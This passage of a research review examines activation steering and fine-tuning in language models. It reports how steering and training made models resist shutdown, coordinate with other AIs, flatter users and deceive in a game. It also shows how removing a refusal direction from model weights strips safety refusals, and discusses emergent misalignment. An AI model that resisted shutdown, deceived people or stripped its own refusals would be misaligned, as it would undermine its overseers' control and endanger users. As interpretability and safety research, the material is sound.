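Power-seeking was not among them. The name "survival instinct" is misleading, because a higher score means the model is more willing to be shut down, and the instructions for rating free text give the top score to a model comfortable with deactivation. Adding the vector made a model say it would not resist being unplugged, while subtracting it made the model withhold its consent.

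### Uneven results across seven behaviours

The researchers scored multiple-choice answers by the average probability, over 50 held-out questions, that the model assigned to the option matching the behaviour. GPT-4 rated each free-text answer from 0 to 10. Each cell in the table gives the scores for multipliers of −1 (vector subtracted), 0 (no steering) and +1 (vector added), in that order. All results use layer 13.

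| Behaviour | 13B, multiple choice | 7B, multiple choice | 7B, free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Myopic reward | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
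| Survival instinct (higher = accepts shutdown) | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Steering worked most clearly on corrigibility and survival instinct. In the 13B model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the survival instinct vector raised the probability of accepting shutdown from 0.35 to 0.63. When the model had a system prompt to stay alive above all else, adding the vector still raised that probability from 0.26 to 0.54.

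Sycophancy was an exception, because both adding and subtracting the vector made sycophantic multiple-choice answers less likely in both models. In the 7B model's free text, adding the vector did increase sycophancy, but only from 0.58 to 1.26 out of 10. The refusal vector had a large effect on the 7B model's multiple-choice answers, but the free-text score barely moved from 4.6. Panickssery and colleagues describe the method as working for all seven behaviours, which is too generous given these figures.

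Arditi and colleagues later found vectors that made chat models of similar size refuse even harmless requests, so a direction can control refusal even though Panickssery and colleagues' vector had only a weak effect in free text. The results may differ because Panickssery and colleagues took their vector from answer letters, while Arditi and colleagues took theirs from the point at which a model is about to answer a request. The strength of the steering may matter too, as Panickssery and colleagues kept their multipliers small to avoid making the text worse.

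Steering had only small effects on general knowledge. On a simplified version of MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, the 13B model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it.

The multiple-choice tests used new questions in the same format as the questions used to make the vectors. For most behaviours, the free-text prompts were held-out questions without the answer options. The researchers wrote new free-text questions only for sycophancy, to cover a wider range of situations. The results show that a vector can carry over from choosing a letter to writing an answer, but they test breadth across topics less directly than the refusal experiments did.

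### Vectors from the base model

Panickssery and colleagues also calculated vectors from the 7B base model and added them to the chat model. The vectors still changed its behaviour considerably, especially between layers 10 and 15. Base and chat vectors for the same behaviour generally became less similar in later layers, but their similarity peaked between layers 7 and 15. They infer that chat training changed the model's representations less in those layers than in others.

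As with refusal, this suggests that pre-training produces directions that later training can use. The evidence here is causal because a direction from the base model steered the chat model, whereas Arditi and colleagues only compared activations. But the experiment covers only one pair of models, and it does not show whether the same directions control the base model's own behaviour or which of them a particular training task would affect.

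### How reliable steering vectors are

The choice of examples can change a direction substantially. When Zou and colleagues derived truthfulness directions from small sets of questions, a few runs performed much worse than average, which they attribute to PCA picking up superficial features of the sample. On TruthfulQA, the accuracy of the 13B model's reading vectors had a standard deviation across runs of 4.6 percentage points with one source of examples and 0.8 with another.

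A vector's effect also depends on the layer where it is applied. Panickssery and colleagues found that a vector from layer 13 of the 7B model also worked at other layers, and had an even larger effect at some earlier ones, but the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by this point the model may already have used the relevant information, so changing it has little influence on the answer.

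*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared different places to intervene within a layer. It studied a narrower kind of sycophancy, in which a model gives a correct answer but abandons it after the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" An attention module has several heads, each of which gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way. The researchers trained probes on individual heads, the MLPs and the residual stream, and used each probe's direction for steering. The table shows how often two small models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one.

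| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction in MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream detected sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy, but steering with its direction did not reduce the switching rate. In Llama, steering the residual stream did no better than steering the attention heads in a random direction. The effect of residual-stream steering also did not grow steadily with its strength. Steering selected attention heads worked better and more predictably in both models, but the benefits varied between question sets. In Gemma, it reduced the switching rate from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU but only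 from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of science questions.

The attention patterns may explain this. When Gemma wrote its second answer, the heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while those with the least accurate probes spread their attention more evenly over the conversation. Steering the first group may therefore weaken the objection's influence before it reaches the rest of the network.

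These results fit poorly with the idea that one residual-stream direction controls sycophancy, but they don't rule it out. Genadi and colleagues found their directions by logistic regression, and Marks and Tegmark had shown that such directions can classify statements well while having little effect on the model's answers. Zou and colleagues saw the same problem when they compared ways of finding a direction for how pleasant a situation is. A direction computed from the difference in means might have steered sycophancy better at the same location. Panickssery and colleagues used that method with mixed results, but they studied a different kind of sycophancy, agreement with a user's stated views. Neither experiment tested whether one direction controls both kinds, as a general sycophancy direction would have to.

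## Whether changing one trait changes others

By 2024 researchers had vectors for refusal, honesty, sycophancy, corrigibility and several other traits. Having a separate vector for each trait does not show that any two traits share a direction, because an activation with thousands of entries has room for thousands of directions at right angles to one another. Moving an activation along one of these directions leaves its components along the others unchanged at that layer. Evidence for the second link, that several traits share a direction, can come from measuring the angle between two vectors or from changing one trait and measuring another.

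### The geometry of overlap

Let a and b be directions of length 1 for two traits. Moving an activation by a distance s along a changes its component along b by s times their cosine similarity, a·b. For example, if s = 8 and the cosine similarity is 0.3, the component along b rises by 2.4.

Some overlap between a and b arises by chance. If a is the first axis, the cosine is the first entry of b. The squares of b's entries add to 1, so if b is random with d entries, each square averages 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d. With 4,096 entries, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. At that cosine, moving eight units along a shifts the reading along b by 0.125. A cosine of 0.3 is about 19 times the chance level.

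This baseline is probably too low for real trait vectors. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and researchers often derive their vectors from similar prompts. If the vectors effectively varied within only 100 dimensions, two unrelated vectors would typically have a cosine of about 1/10 by chance. A fairer comparison would use vectors derived in the same way for unrelated properties, such as text length.

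Unlike adding direction a, removing it changes an activation x's component along b by −(a·x)(a·b), so the side effect is large only if x had a large component along a. Removal also leaves most of b intact if the cosine between them is 0.3, because the part of b at right angles to a has a length of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95. A model without its refusal direction could therefore still represent an honesty direction that partly overlapped with it.

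A side effect on behaviour does not prove that two directions overlap, because later layers can connect directions that are at right angles, as Wollschläger and colleagues found for refusal. To separate the two explanations, a researcher can take the overlapping part out of the vector and steer with the rest:

a′ = a − (a·b)b

If the side effect disappears, the overlap probably caused it. If it persists, the traits are connected in some other way.

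The early papers include few comparisons between vectors for different traits. Panickssery and colleagues report cosines between vectors for the same behaviour, taken from different layers or from the base and chat models, but none between vectors for different behaviours. Joad and colleagues measured cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, but only between kinds of refusal. Most of the early evidence on separate traits comes from how models behave.

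### Refusal and truthfulness

To check for side effects, Arditi and colleagues altered each model's weights so that no layer could write along the refusal direction, which is mathematically equivalent to removing that direction from the activations. They then gave the original and altered models the same standard tests. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for the largest model of each family. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

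| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 3.2 points on average, and within each family, larger models lost less. The average change on MMLU was only about half a point. Qwen 7B was the clearest exception, losing 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K. The TruthfulQA drop is so consistent that it is unlikely to be noise, and general damage to the models does not explain it well.

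One possible explanation is that refusal and truthfulness share a direction. Arditi and colleagues suggest another: TruthfulQA comes close to the topics that models refuse, as its categories include misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rejected the premise. The altered model said there was no definitive proof, but then listed reasons why governments might not acknowledge "the truth".

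On this account, removing the refusal direction makes a model less likely to push back against a question, which lowers its TruthfulQA score. The lower score need not mean that the model has become less honest in general. The altered models could still push back in some cases. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, the altered 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model corrected the user and explained why the Earth is round.

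Arditi and colleagues report only overall scores, but scores by category would help decide between the explanations. If the drop came only from questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, it would be a side effect of the test's subject matter. A similar drop on questions about proverbs or the weather would be better evidence of a shared direction.

### Sycophancy and truthfulness

Panickssery and colleagues expected that adding the sycophancy vector would make a model endorse misconceptions it predicted the user held. They tested this on a two-option version of TruthfulQA and measured the average probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

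The effects were in the predicted direction but small. In the 13B model, subtracting the vector raised the score from 0.60 to 0.62 and adding it lowered the score to 0.57. In the 7B model, subtracting it raised the score by 0.01 and adding it lowered the score by 0.05.

The results behind these averages varied a lot by category. In the 13B model, subtracting the vector raised the score and adding it lowered the score, as predicted, in only 12 of the 32 categories. The effect was largest for misinformation, where the score was 0.73 without steering, 0.84 with the vector subtracted and 0.57 with it added. For religion, subtracting the vector lowered the score and adding it raised the score. For stereotypes, both lowered the score. Some of this variation may be noise, but the vector doesn't seem to control truthfulness across topics.

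The same vector also affected general knowledge. Subtracting it lowered the 13B model's MMLU score by 0.05, while adding it raised the score by 0.01. The TruthfulQA gain therefore can't be part of a general gain in accuracy, which makes a specific link with misconceptions more plausible. But the unintended MMLU loss was larger than the TruthfulQA gain.

Subtracting any of the seven vectors except refusal, not just the sycophancy vector, lowered the MMLU score by between 0.02 and 0.06. The vectors may share a component that has little to do with the traits, perhaps because the researchers derived them all from two-option questions. Such a component could cause similar side effects even if the model represented the traits separately.

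Panickssery and colleagues say the relationship between sycophancy and common misconceptions needs more investigation. Their result is suggestive but hard to treat as established, because it comes from two models in the same family.

### Happiness and refusal

Emotion vectors were another early hint that traits might be linked. In 2023, researchers derived a happiness vector from short scenarios and added it to a Llama 2 chat model. The model became more compliant with harmful requests, although the researchers had not targeted refusal. A sadness vector did not have this effect.

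Happiness and refusal may share a direction, so that making the model happier also makes it less cautious. But the happiness vector could also have acted through style. Cheerful replies often open with eager agreement, and a model that has begun by agreeing is less likely to go on to refuse. The comparison with sadness provides little help in choosing between these explanations. The unsteered model already refused the requests, so the experiment could not show whether sadness makes refusal more likely.

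### What removing refusal left unchanged

Arditi and colleagues also reported evidence against widespread side effects. They gave a random sample of harmless instructions to the original and altered versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and found the answers essentially indistinguishable, and often identical. They took these preliminary experiments to suggest that removing the refusal direction does not change a model's chat personality or its behaviour outside refusal.

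They also asked the model which of five requests it should accept. Two were harmless, and three were of a kind it had previously refused. The altered model chose the same two as the original, but its reasons for rejecting the others no longer made sense. For example, it rejected a request for instructions for making a weapon, saying this was a factual question and not a creative one. The alteration had therefore changed what the model did without changing what it said it should do. A wholesale change in its values would more likely have changed both.

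This check was too limited to rule out entanglement. The paper shows three pairs of answers from one model, and the prompts, such as one for five foods native to Mexico, were unlikely to draw malicious answers even from a malicious model. Arditi and colleagues didn't test whether the altered models' answers to open questions would contain unrequested malicious advice or hostility towards humans. The answers were also likely to look alike because the researchers had discarded any direction whose removal noticeably changed predictions on harmless prompts.

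Side effects also depend on how a researcher intervenes. Arditi and colleagues compared removing the refusal direction with subtracting the refusal vector at one layer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both reduced the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 95% to 1%. To measure side effects, they had the original model answer everyday instructions and calculated how poorly each version of the model predicted those answers. This error, called cross-entropy loss, was 0.195 for the original model, 0.213 after removal and 0.441 after subtraction.

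The researchers suggest a geometric reason for this difference. Activations on harmless prompts are already low along the refusal direction, so removing the direction changes them little, while subtracting it pushes them well outside the model's normal range. Two interventions on the same direction can therefore have the same effect on the target trait but very different side effects. If subtraction also changes another trait, these unusual activations could be the cause, even if the two traits have nothing in common.

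### Side effects across many behaviours

*SteeringSafety* (2025), a later benchmark by Vincent Siu and colleagues, measured side effects more systematically by applying several steering methods to several models and testing behaviours that the steering did not target. Social behaviours and normative judgement (judgement about what is right) changed most, whichever trait the researchers steered. Entanglement, the benchmark's measure of side effects, exceeded 10% for these behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and reached about 5% in the other models. Reasoning ability was mostly unaffected.

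The most consistent side effect of suppressing refusal was worse social behaviour. Models became more sycophantic and did more to keep users engaged. But toxicity did not increase in every model, which it should have if refusal lay on a general axis from good to bad conduct.

Other side effects varied too much to fit a fixed set of shared directions. Steering models on hallucination shifted political views opposite ways in different models, and reducing one kind of bias could make another worse. Siu and colleagues conclude that side effects depend on the combination of method, model and target. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, who published their own steering experiments in 2026, point out that the benchmark does not check whether steered text remains coherent. Some of the measured changes may therefore reflect incoherent text rather than a change in another trait.

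The link between refusal and sycophancy nonetheless fits the earlier results. A model goes along with its user when it refuses less, agrees more readily or accepts the false premise of a question. Happiness may have a similar effect. These effects may therefore reflect a shared tendency towards compliance, or several related ones.

Such a tendency would not naturally lead to emergent misalignment, in which models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code gave malicious answers to people who had not asked for them. Someone extrapolating from the side effects of suppressing refusal would have expected a more obliging and perhaps less accurate model, but would have had much less reason to expect a hostile one.

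### An honesty vector in a misaligned model

A more direct test is to correct one trait in a model that is already broadly misaligned and see whether this also corrects the rest. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3.3 70B broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice, then steered it with an honesty vector from the original model.

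The researchers derived the vector from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a particular mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and an affected user asked about it. The instructions for the honest and dishonest answers were identical except for the last part, which told the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. They used logistic regression to separate the activations of the two sets of answers, and the resulting direction closely matched the difference between the sets' mean activations.

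Instead of adding the same vector everywhere, they adjusted only tokens whose reading along the honesty direction fell below a threshold m. Let v̂ be the honesty direction, with length 1, and ρ = v̂·x the reading for a token. When ρ was below m, they used one of two methods:

Fixed target: x′ = x + (s − ρ)v̂

Reflection: x′ = x + 2α(m − ρ)v̂

The first sets the reading to a chosen value s. The second, reflection, moves the reading across the threshold m by an amount that depends on how far below m it started. If m = 1 and the original reading ρ = −1, reflection with α = 1 gives a reading of 3, which is as far above the threshold as the original was below it. With α = 4, the strength the researchers selected for honesty, the reading becomes 15.

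They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs when pressured to lie. The table gives the results.

| Model | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score | MASK honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned on risky financial advice | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| Fine-tuned, honesty steering with fixed target | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
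| Fine-tuned, honesty steering with reflection | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Fine-tuning on one narrow topic reduced honesty and produced misaligned answers. Steering towards honesty reduced the misaligned answers, so honesty and alignment are connected in some way. But even though steering raised honesty far above its original level, more than half of the misaligned answers remained, and the average alignment score recovered less than a third of what it had lost.

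This is roughly what partial overlap would produce. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations by

d = −kv̂ + u

where k is the size of the shift away from honesty and u is at right angles to the honesty direction. Steering along v̂ can cancel the first part but leaves u unchanged at that layer. On this reading, a large part of the misalignment lies outside the honesty direction. The remaining misalignment could also have arisen later in the network, because the researchers steered at layer 26 of 80 and the fine-tuned weights in the layers after it were still active.

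General damage from steering could have contributed to the improvement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Reflection reduced misaligned answers more than the fixed-target method did, yet it did less harm to the original model's MMLU accuracy. At the strengths selected for honesty, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.9% with reflection and to 65.8% with the fixed-target method. The researchers attribute the larger drop to ordinary text falling below the honesty threshold in this model, which caused the fixed-target method to alter tokens that needed no correction. In a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the fixed-target method changed MMLU accuracy by at most about 0.6 points.

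The loss of ability matters more in Herbster and colleagues' experiment with a version of the social game Among Us, where two impostors must deceive the rest of the crew to win. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the fixed-target method and to 80% with reflection. Herbster and colleagues attribute the increase to honesty, arguing that neither method measurably reduces ability. Their MMLU results contradict this for the fixed-target method, so the impostors in that condition may have lost partly because they played worse. The reflection result is better evidence that the vector controls honesty in an unfamiliar setting.

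Herbster and colleagues also conclude that emergent misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction, because steering with the original model's vector still worked after fine-tuning. That conclusion does not rest on a measured angle. If fine-tuning had rotated the direction by 60 degrees, the cosine between the old and new directions would be 0.5, so a step along the old one would still move activations half as far along the new one. With steering this strong, that might be enough for the old vector to work. Deriving the honesty direction again from the fine-tuned model and measuring its cosine with the original would test the claim directly.

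It is also unclear whether honesty is the only trait whose vector would reduce the misaligned answers. The researchers had vectors for compassion and non-toxicity, but they used only the honesty vector, and on only one fine-tuned model. If the compassion vector had reduced the misaligned answers by a similar amount, that would suggest several traits share a component of good conduct. The connection would be more specific to honesty if the other vectors had failed.

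## What early fine-tuning experiments showed about spread

In 2024, few experiments had examined how training, as well as steering, changes a trait. Panickssery and colleagues had fine-tuned a model towards and away from the seven behaviours for which they had steering vectors. Another group had trained a model on true or false answers and tested it on other topics, and three more groups had compared the internals of models before and after fine-tuning. None of these studies looked for emergent misalignment, which had not yet been discovered.

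### Training on answer letters

Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B Llama 2 chat model on the two-option questions they had used to calculate their vectors, with between 290 and 1,000 questions per behaviour. For each behaviour, they trained one model on the matching answers and another on the opposite answers, each for one pass through the questions. They then tested the models on 50 free-text prompts and 50 held-out questions, as in the steering experiments, but counted how often each model chose the trained answer.

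The paper's main text gives the scale for GPT-4's free-text ratings as 1 to 10, but the instructions to GPT-4 specify 0 to 10, and only that scale allows averages below 1.

| Behaviour | Free text, before training | Free text, trained towards | Free text, trained against | Held-out accuracy, towards / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival instinct (higher = accepts shutdown) | 4.75 | 8.86 | 0.00 | 90% / 64% |
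| Corrigibility | 2.82 | 6.49 | 1.60 | 96% / 88% |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.26 | 3.66 | 0.20 | 84% / 88% |
| Myopic reward | 1.65 | 3.50 | 0.92 | 100% / 100% |
| Hallucination | 3.28 | 5.12 | 3.96 | 100% / 70% |
| Refusal | 4.62 | 5.34 | 4.34 | 100% / 100% |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 44% / 90% |

Although the models had trained only on choosing a letter, training towards a behaviour raised its free-text score in six of the seven cases. The effect spread within a trait, from multiple choice to free text. This spread was weak for refusal, where both models learned to choose the letters perfectly but their free-text scores differed by only one point.

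The model trained towards sycophancy chose the sycophantic option on only 44% of held-out multiple-choice questions, which is no better than guessing. Panickssery and colleagues describe sycophancy as a failure to generalise from multiple-choice questions to free text, but this model had not learned the behaviour in multiple-choice format either. The model trained against sycophancy is a better example of a failure to spread. It reached 90% accuracy, but its free-text score stayed at 0.58, although a score that low had little room to fall.

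Training against acceptance of shutdown also had an odd result. In the multiple-choice test, the average probability of the accepting answer barely moved, from 0.34 to 0.35, but the free-text score fell to 0.00, which means GPT-4 gave all 50 answers the lowest rating. The model may have become strongly opposed to shutdown only in free text, or it may have given the same stock reply to every question. It is hard to tell because the paper includes sample answers from steered models but not from fine-tuned ones.

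The researchers used fine-tuning mainly as a baseline for steering and did not tune the learning rate, the number of passes through the data or the training objective. They report accuracy above 90% on most test sets, but their figures show this for only six of the 14 models. Better settings might have produced stronger effects, so the weak results are poor evidence about the limits of fine-tuning.

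### Adding vectors to the fine-tuned models

The researchers also steered the fine-tuned models, which was the closest they came to comparing a direction with a weight update. In the model trained against myopic reward, adding the myopic reward vector raised the probability of choosing the short-term option in multiple-choice questions only from 0.00 to 0.01. In free text, the same vector raised that model's score from 0.92 to 6.00, nearly the 6.16 that the model trained towards myopic reward reached with the vector added.

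So the training had fixed the choice of letter firmly but left free text easy to steer. The model may have learned mostly a rule for two-option questions. Or the vector may have had a similar effect in both formats, but one that didn't show because the probability was so close to zero. Panickssery and colleagues suggest that steering may generalise better than fine-tuning because it acts on representations the model already has.

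Adding the refusal vector to the model trained to refuse lowered its free-text score from 5.34 to 4.42. If the vector and the training had pushed the model in the same direction, the score should have risen or levelled off. The researchers did not measure how far training had moved the activations along any of the vectors, so the degree of overlap is unknown.

They also scored each of the 14 models only on the behaviour it was trained on. Running all seven tests on every model would have given 98 results instead of 14, without requiring any new questions. The other 84 would have shown, for example, whether a model trained to resist shutdown also became more willing to side with other AIs against humans. The experiment therefore gives evidence about breadth within a trait but doesn't test entanglement across traits.

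Even the full table would have been an imperfect guide to emergent misalignment. The training questions were explicitly about the model's dispositions, such as whether it would consent to a change in its programming, while a coding task with insecure answers doesn't mention dispositions.

### Truthfulness across topics

The early experiment that most resembles the later ones concerned truthfulness. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) noted that internet text comes from many sources, some mostly reliable and some not. Reliable sources may share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can predict text better if it infers which group a passage comes from. The researchers call such a group a persona and propose that a model infers from a question whether a truthful or an untruthful persona would answer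 it.

If this is right, training a model on true answers to some questions should make it more truthful on unrelated ones, because the training strengthens the persona and not just the individual facts. To test this, they used a rank-16 low-rank adapter to fine-tune Alpaca, a Llama model already trained on the Alpaca instruction set. They trained one version on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and another on false answers, then tested them on the remaining 164 questions, whose facts do not follow from the training examples. For instance, learning that blood type doesn't influence personality does not help a model answer whether one day's weather reflects the climate.

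The table gives the percentage of truthful answers. An automated judge and the researchers both rated the answers to TruthfulQA. The researchers also rated answers to 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, BigBench.

| Training | TruthfulQA, automated judge | TruthfulQA, human rating | BigBench, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
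| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA (control) | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO (control) | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Training on equally large control samples of ordinary questions and answers did not make the model more truthful, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain. The gain also appeared when the researchers withheld whole categories from training, such as a group that included stereotypes, conspiracies and superstitions. Fine-tuning on 20% of the questions worked as well as on 80%, which fits the idea that training selects something the model already has.

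Part of the result may reflect models learning to reject a question's premise. Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, and Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the right answer, so a model could improve on every category this way. The BigBench questions offer some check on this, but the rise there from 54.2% to 59.4% is well within the error margins of about ten points either way. The drop to 30.7% after training on false answers is clearer, so there is stronger evidence that untruthfulness spread to BigBench than that truthfulness did.

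The researchers also tested why such spread might occur by training small models from scratch on arithmetic. Each equation was labeled with the agent that produced it, and each operator had a true meaning and a false one, so an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. In one version of the data, some agents were truthful on nearly everything and others on almost nothing. In the other, each agent was truthful on a different mix of operators, so there was no consistently truthful group.

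The researchers then had each model predict how an agent would use an operator that the agent had never used in training. When the training data contained a truthful group, the model predicted true answers for a truthful agent and false answers for an untruthful one. Without such a group, its predictions showed no clear pattern, and it even predicted false answers for the most truthful agent. At least in this setting, a trait carried over to new cases only if the training text linked the cases through a common kind of source.

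By the same reasoning, training a model on one kind of bad conduct might also lead it to other kinds that tend to come from the same sources. Joshi and colleagues did not test this. They scored only truthfulness, so they could not have noticed if the model trained on falsehoods had also become hostile or reckless.

Before any fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, a probe on Alpaca's activations for the question alone could predict whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts both false alarms and misses) of about 65%, which is above chance but modest. The researchers did not check whether fine-tuning shifted activations along the probe's direction, and they did not compare the weight update with an activation direction.

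### A thin layer over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked inside models to find out what fine-tuning changes. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, they worked mostly with small models whose abilities they could specify exactly. In the main experiment, they first trained a model to count letters in strings, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings in which b often or always appeared exactly once more than a. In those cases, the model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one.

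When the model had rarely counted b's before, fine-tuning added roughly what Jain and colleagues call a wrapper, a small change on top of an ability that stays intact. A probe could still read the number of a's from the activations. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to report that number. Larger learning rates could change the original computation more deeply.

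Researchers found a similar pattern in language models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In one comparison, a fine-tuned model and a control model that had never seen twists both included them in 12% of their stories before this last stage. After 30 training steps, the fine-tuned model included twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept most of what it needed to write twists.

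Taken alone, these results suggest that training a model on insecure code would make a small addition that alters its code and leaves its other behaviour unchanged. But Jain and colleagues also warned that a model's safety training may itself be a wrapper, which fine-tuning on a seemingly unrelated task could remove. They therefore predicted a kind of broad harm from narrow training, but it was greater compliance with harmful requests rather than volunteering malicious answers.

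### A weight update that shifts activations

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made the most direct early comparison between a direction and a weight update. They used preference optimisation to make GPT-2 medium, a small base model, less toxic. They trained it on pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, one toxic and one not, then tested it on 1,199 separate prompts chosen because they tend to produce very toxic text.

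Training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The researchers also subtracted a toxicity direction, found with a probe, from the original model's last-layer activations. At a strength that harmed text quality about as much as training did, this reduced the score to 0.245. The two methods had similar effects on behaviour, but this does not show that they worked in the same way.

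Inside the trained model, the weights had hardly changed. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input, and Lee and colleagues had identified vectors that promote toxic words. Those vectors were almost identical after training, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to their earlier versions. What had changed was how strongly the prompts triggered them. The researchers measured the shift in the activations for each prompt:

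δ = x(trained) − x(original)

In the layer examined most closely, the activations shifted in a consistent direction across prompts, away from the region that triggers the toxic vectors. Tiny changes to many weights in earlier layers added up to this shift.

This result supports the idea that fine-tuning has broad effects, because a shift that is much the same for every prompt resembles a steering vector built into the weights. The shift also appeared on prompts unlike the Wikipedia sentences used in training. But Lee and colleagues measured it only on prompts that invite toxicity, so it may have been smaller or absent elsewhere. Their training task also wasn't narrow in the sense that matters here, because it targeted toxicity itself across many subjects.

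The difference from Jain and colleagues' findings may come from the training method. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the usual penalty in preference training for departing from the original model encourages small changes across all layers. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers usually lacks this penalty, which may allow larger changes concentrated in a few places. A forecaster in 2024 would have had some reason to treat the wrapper result as the better guide to fine-tuning on insecure code, which also trains on example answers.

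### Arithmetic training and a different skill

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a case in which training on one task improved another. They told models what was in each of seven boxes, with statements such as "The apple is in box F", and asked what one box contained. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with a low-rank adapter and one without, both scored 82%. A version fine-tuned on user conversations scored 67%, so the improvement depended on the training task.

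The researchers found 72 attention heads in the original model that could do the task on their own with the same 66% accuracy. They then tested these heads in the arithmetic models, replacing the other heads' outputs with their averages. Accuracy was 73% in the model with the adapter and 72% in the one without, compared with almost zero for randomly chosen sets of heads. The existing mechanism therefore accounted for most of the improved performance. However, the full mechanism in the arithmetic models was larger, with about 175 heads, including most of the original 72.

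Copying activations from these heads into the original model also improved its answers. The original model already used information about the correct object's position to find it, and fine-tuning had strengthened that information.

This result is some evidence that narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects, since training on arithmetic improved the model's ability to keep track of objects, which arithmetic does not obviously require. But a disposition such as honesty or malice may not spread in the same way as an ability. The experiment also examined a set of attention heads rather than a steering direction.

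### What the 2025 experiments added

Betley and colleagues tested models on behavior with no obvious connection to the training task and found misaligned answers. Earlier work, including the study of answer letters, had not included this kind of test. Later researchers also measured separate traits. For example, Herbster and colleagues found that fine-tuning on risky financial advice also made a model less honest.

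In 2023, Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on wrong answers to general questions, similar to the wrong car-maintenance advice that Wang and colleagues later used to produce emergent misalignment. The Alpaca model might have misbehaved more widely if anyone had asked it about other things. But the false answers were mostly popular misconceptions, which people repeat without meaning harm, so the training might equally have made the model inaccurate without causing wider misbehavior.

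The wrapper account needs more revision, because a change confined to coding requests could not affect answers unrelated to code. The 2025 results still fit the broader idea that fine-tuning draws on what a model has already learned, provided that what it draws on is more general than the training task.

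## How a narrow weight update can act like a steering vector

The third link is that a narrow weight update moves a model's activations along a shared direction, even on prompts unlike the training examples. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, whereas the effect of a weight update depends on the input. The arithmetic of a single training step shows when the two have nearly the same effect.

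### One training step

Take a linear layer, which turns an input x into an output y = Wx. Training scores the model on each example with a loss L, which is low when the model gives the example's answer a high probability. The error signal d is the gradient of L with respect to y, meaning that each entry of d is the rate at which L rises as that entry of y increases. Gradient descent changes the weights by

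ΔW = −η d xᵀ

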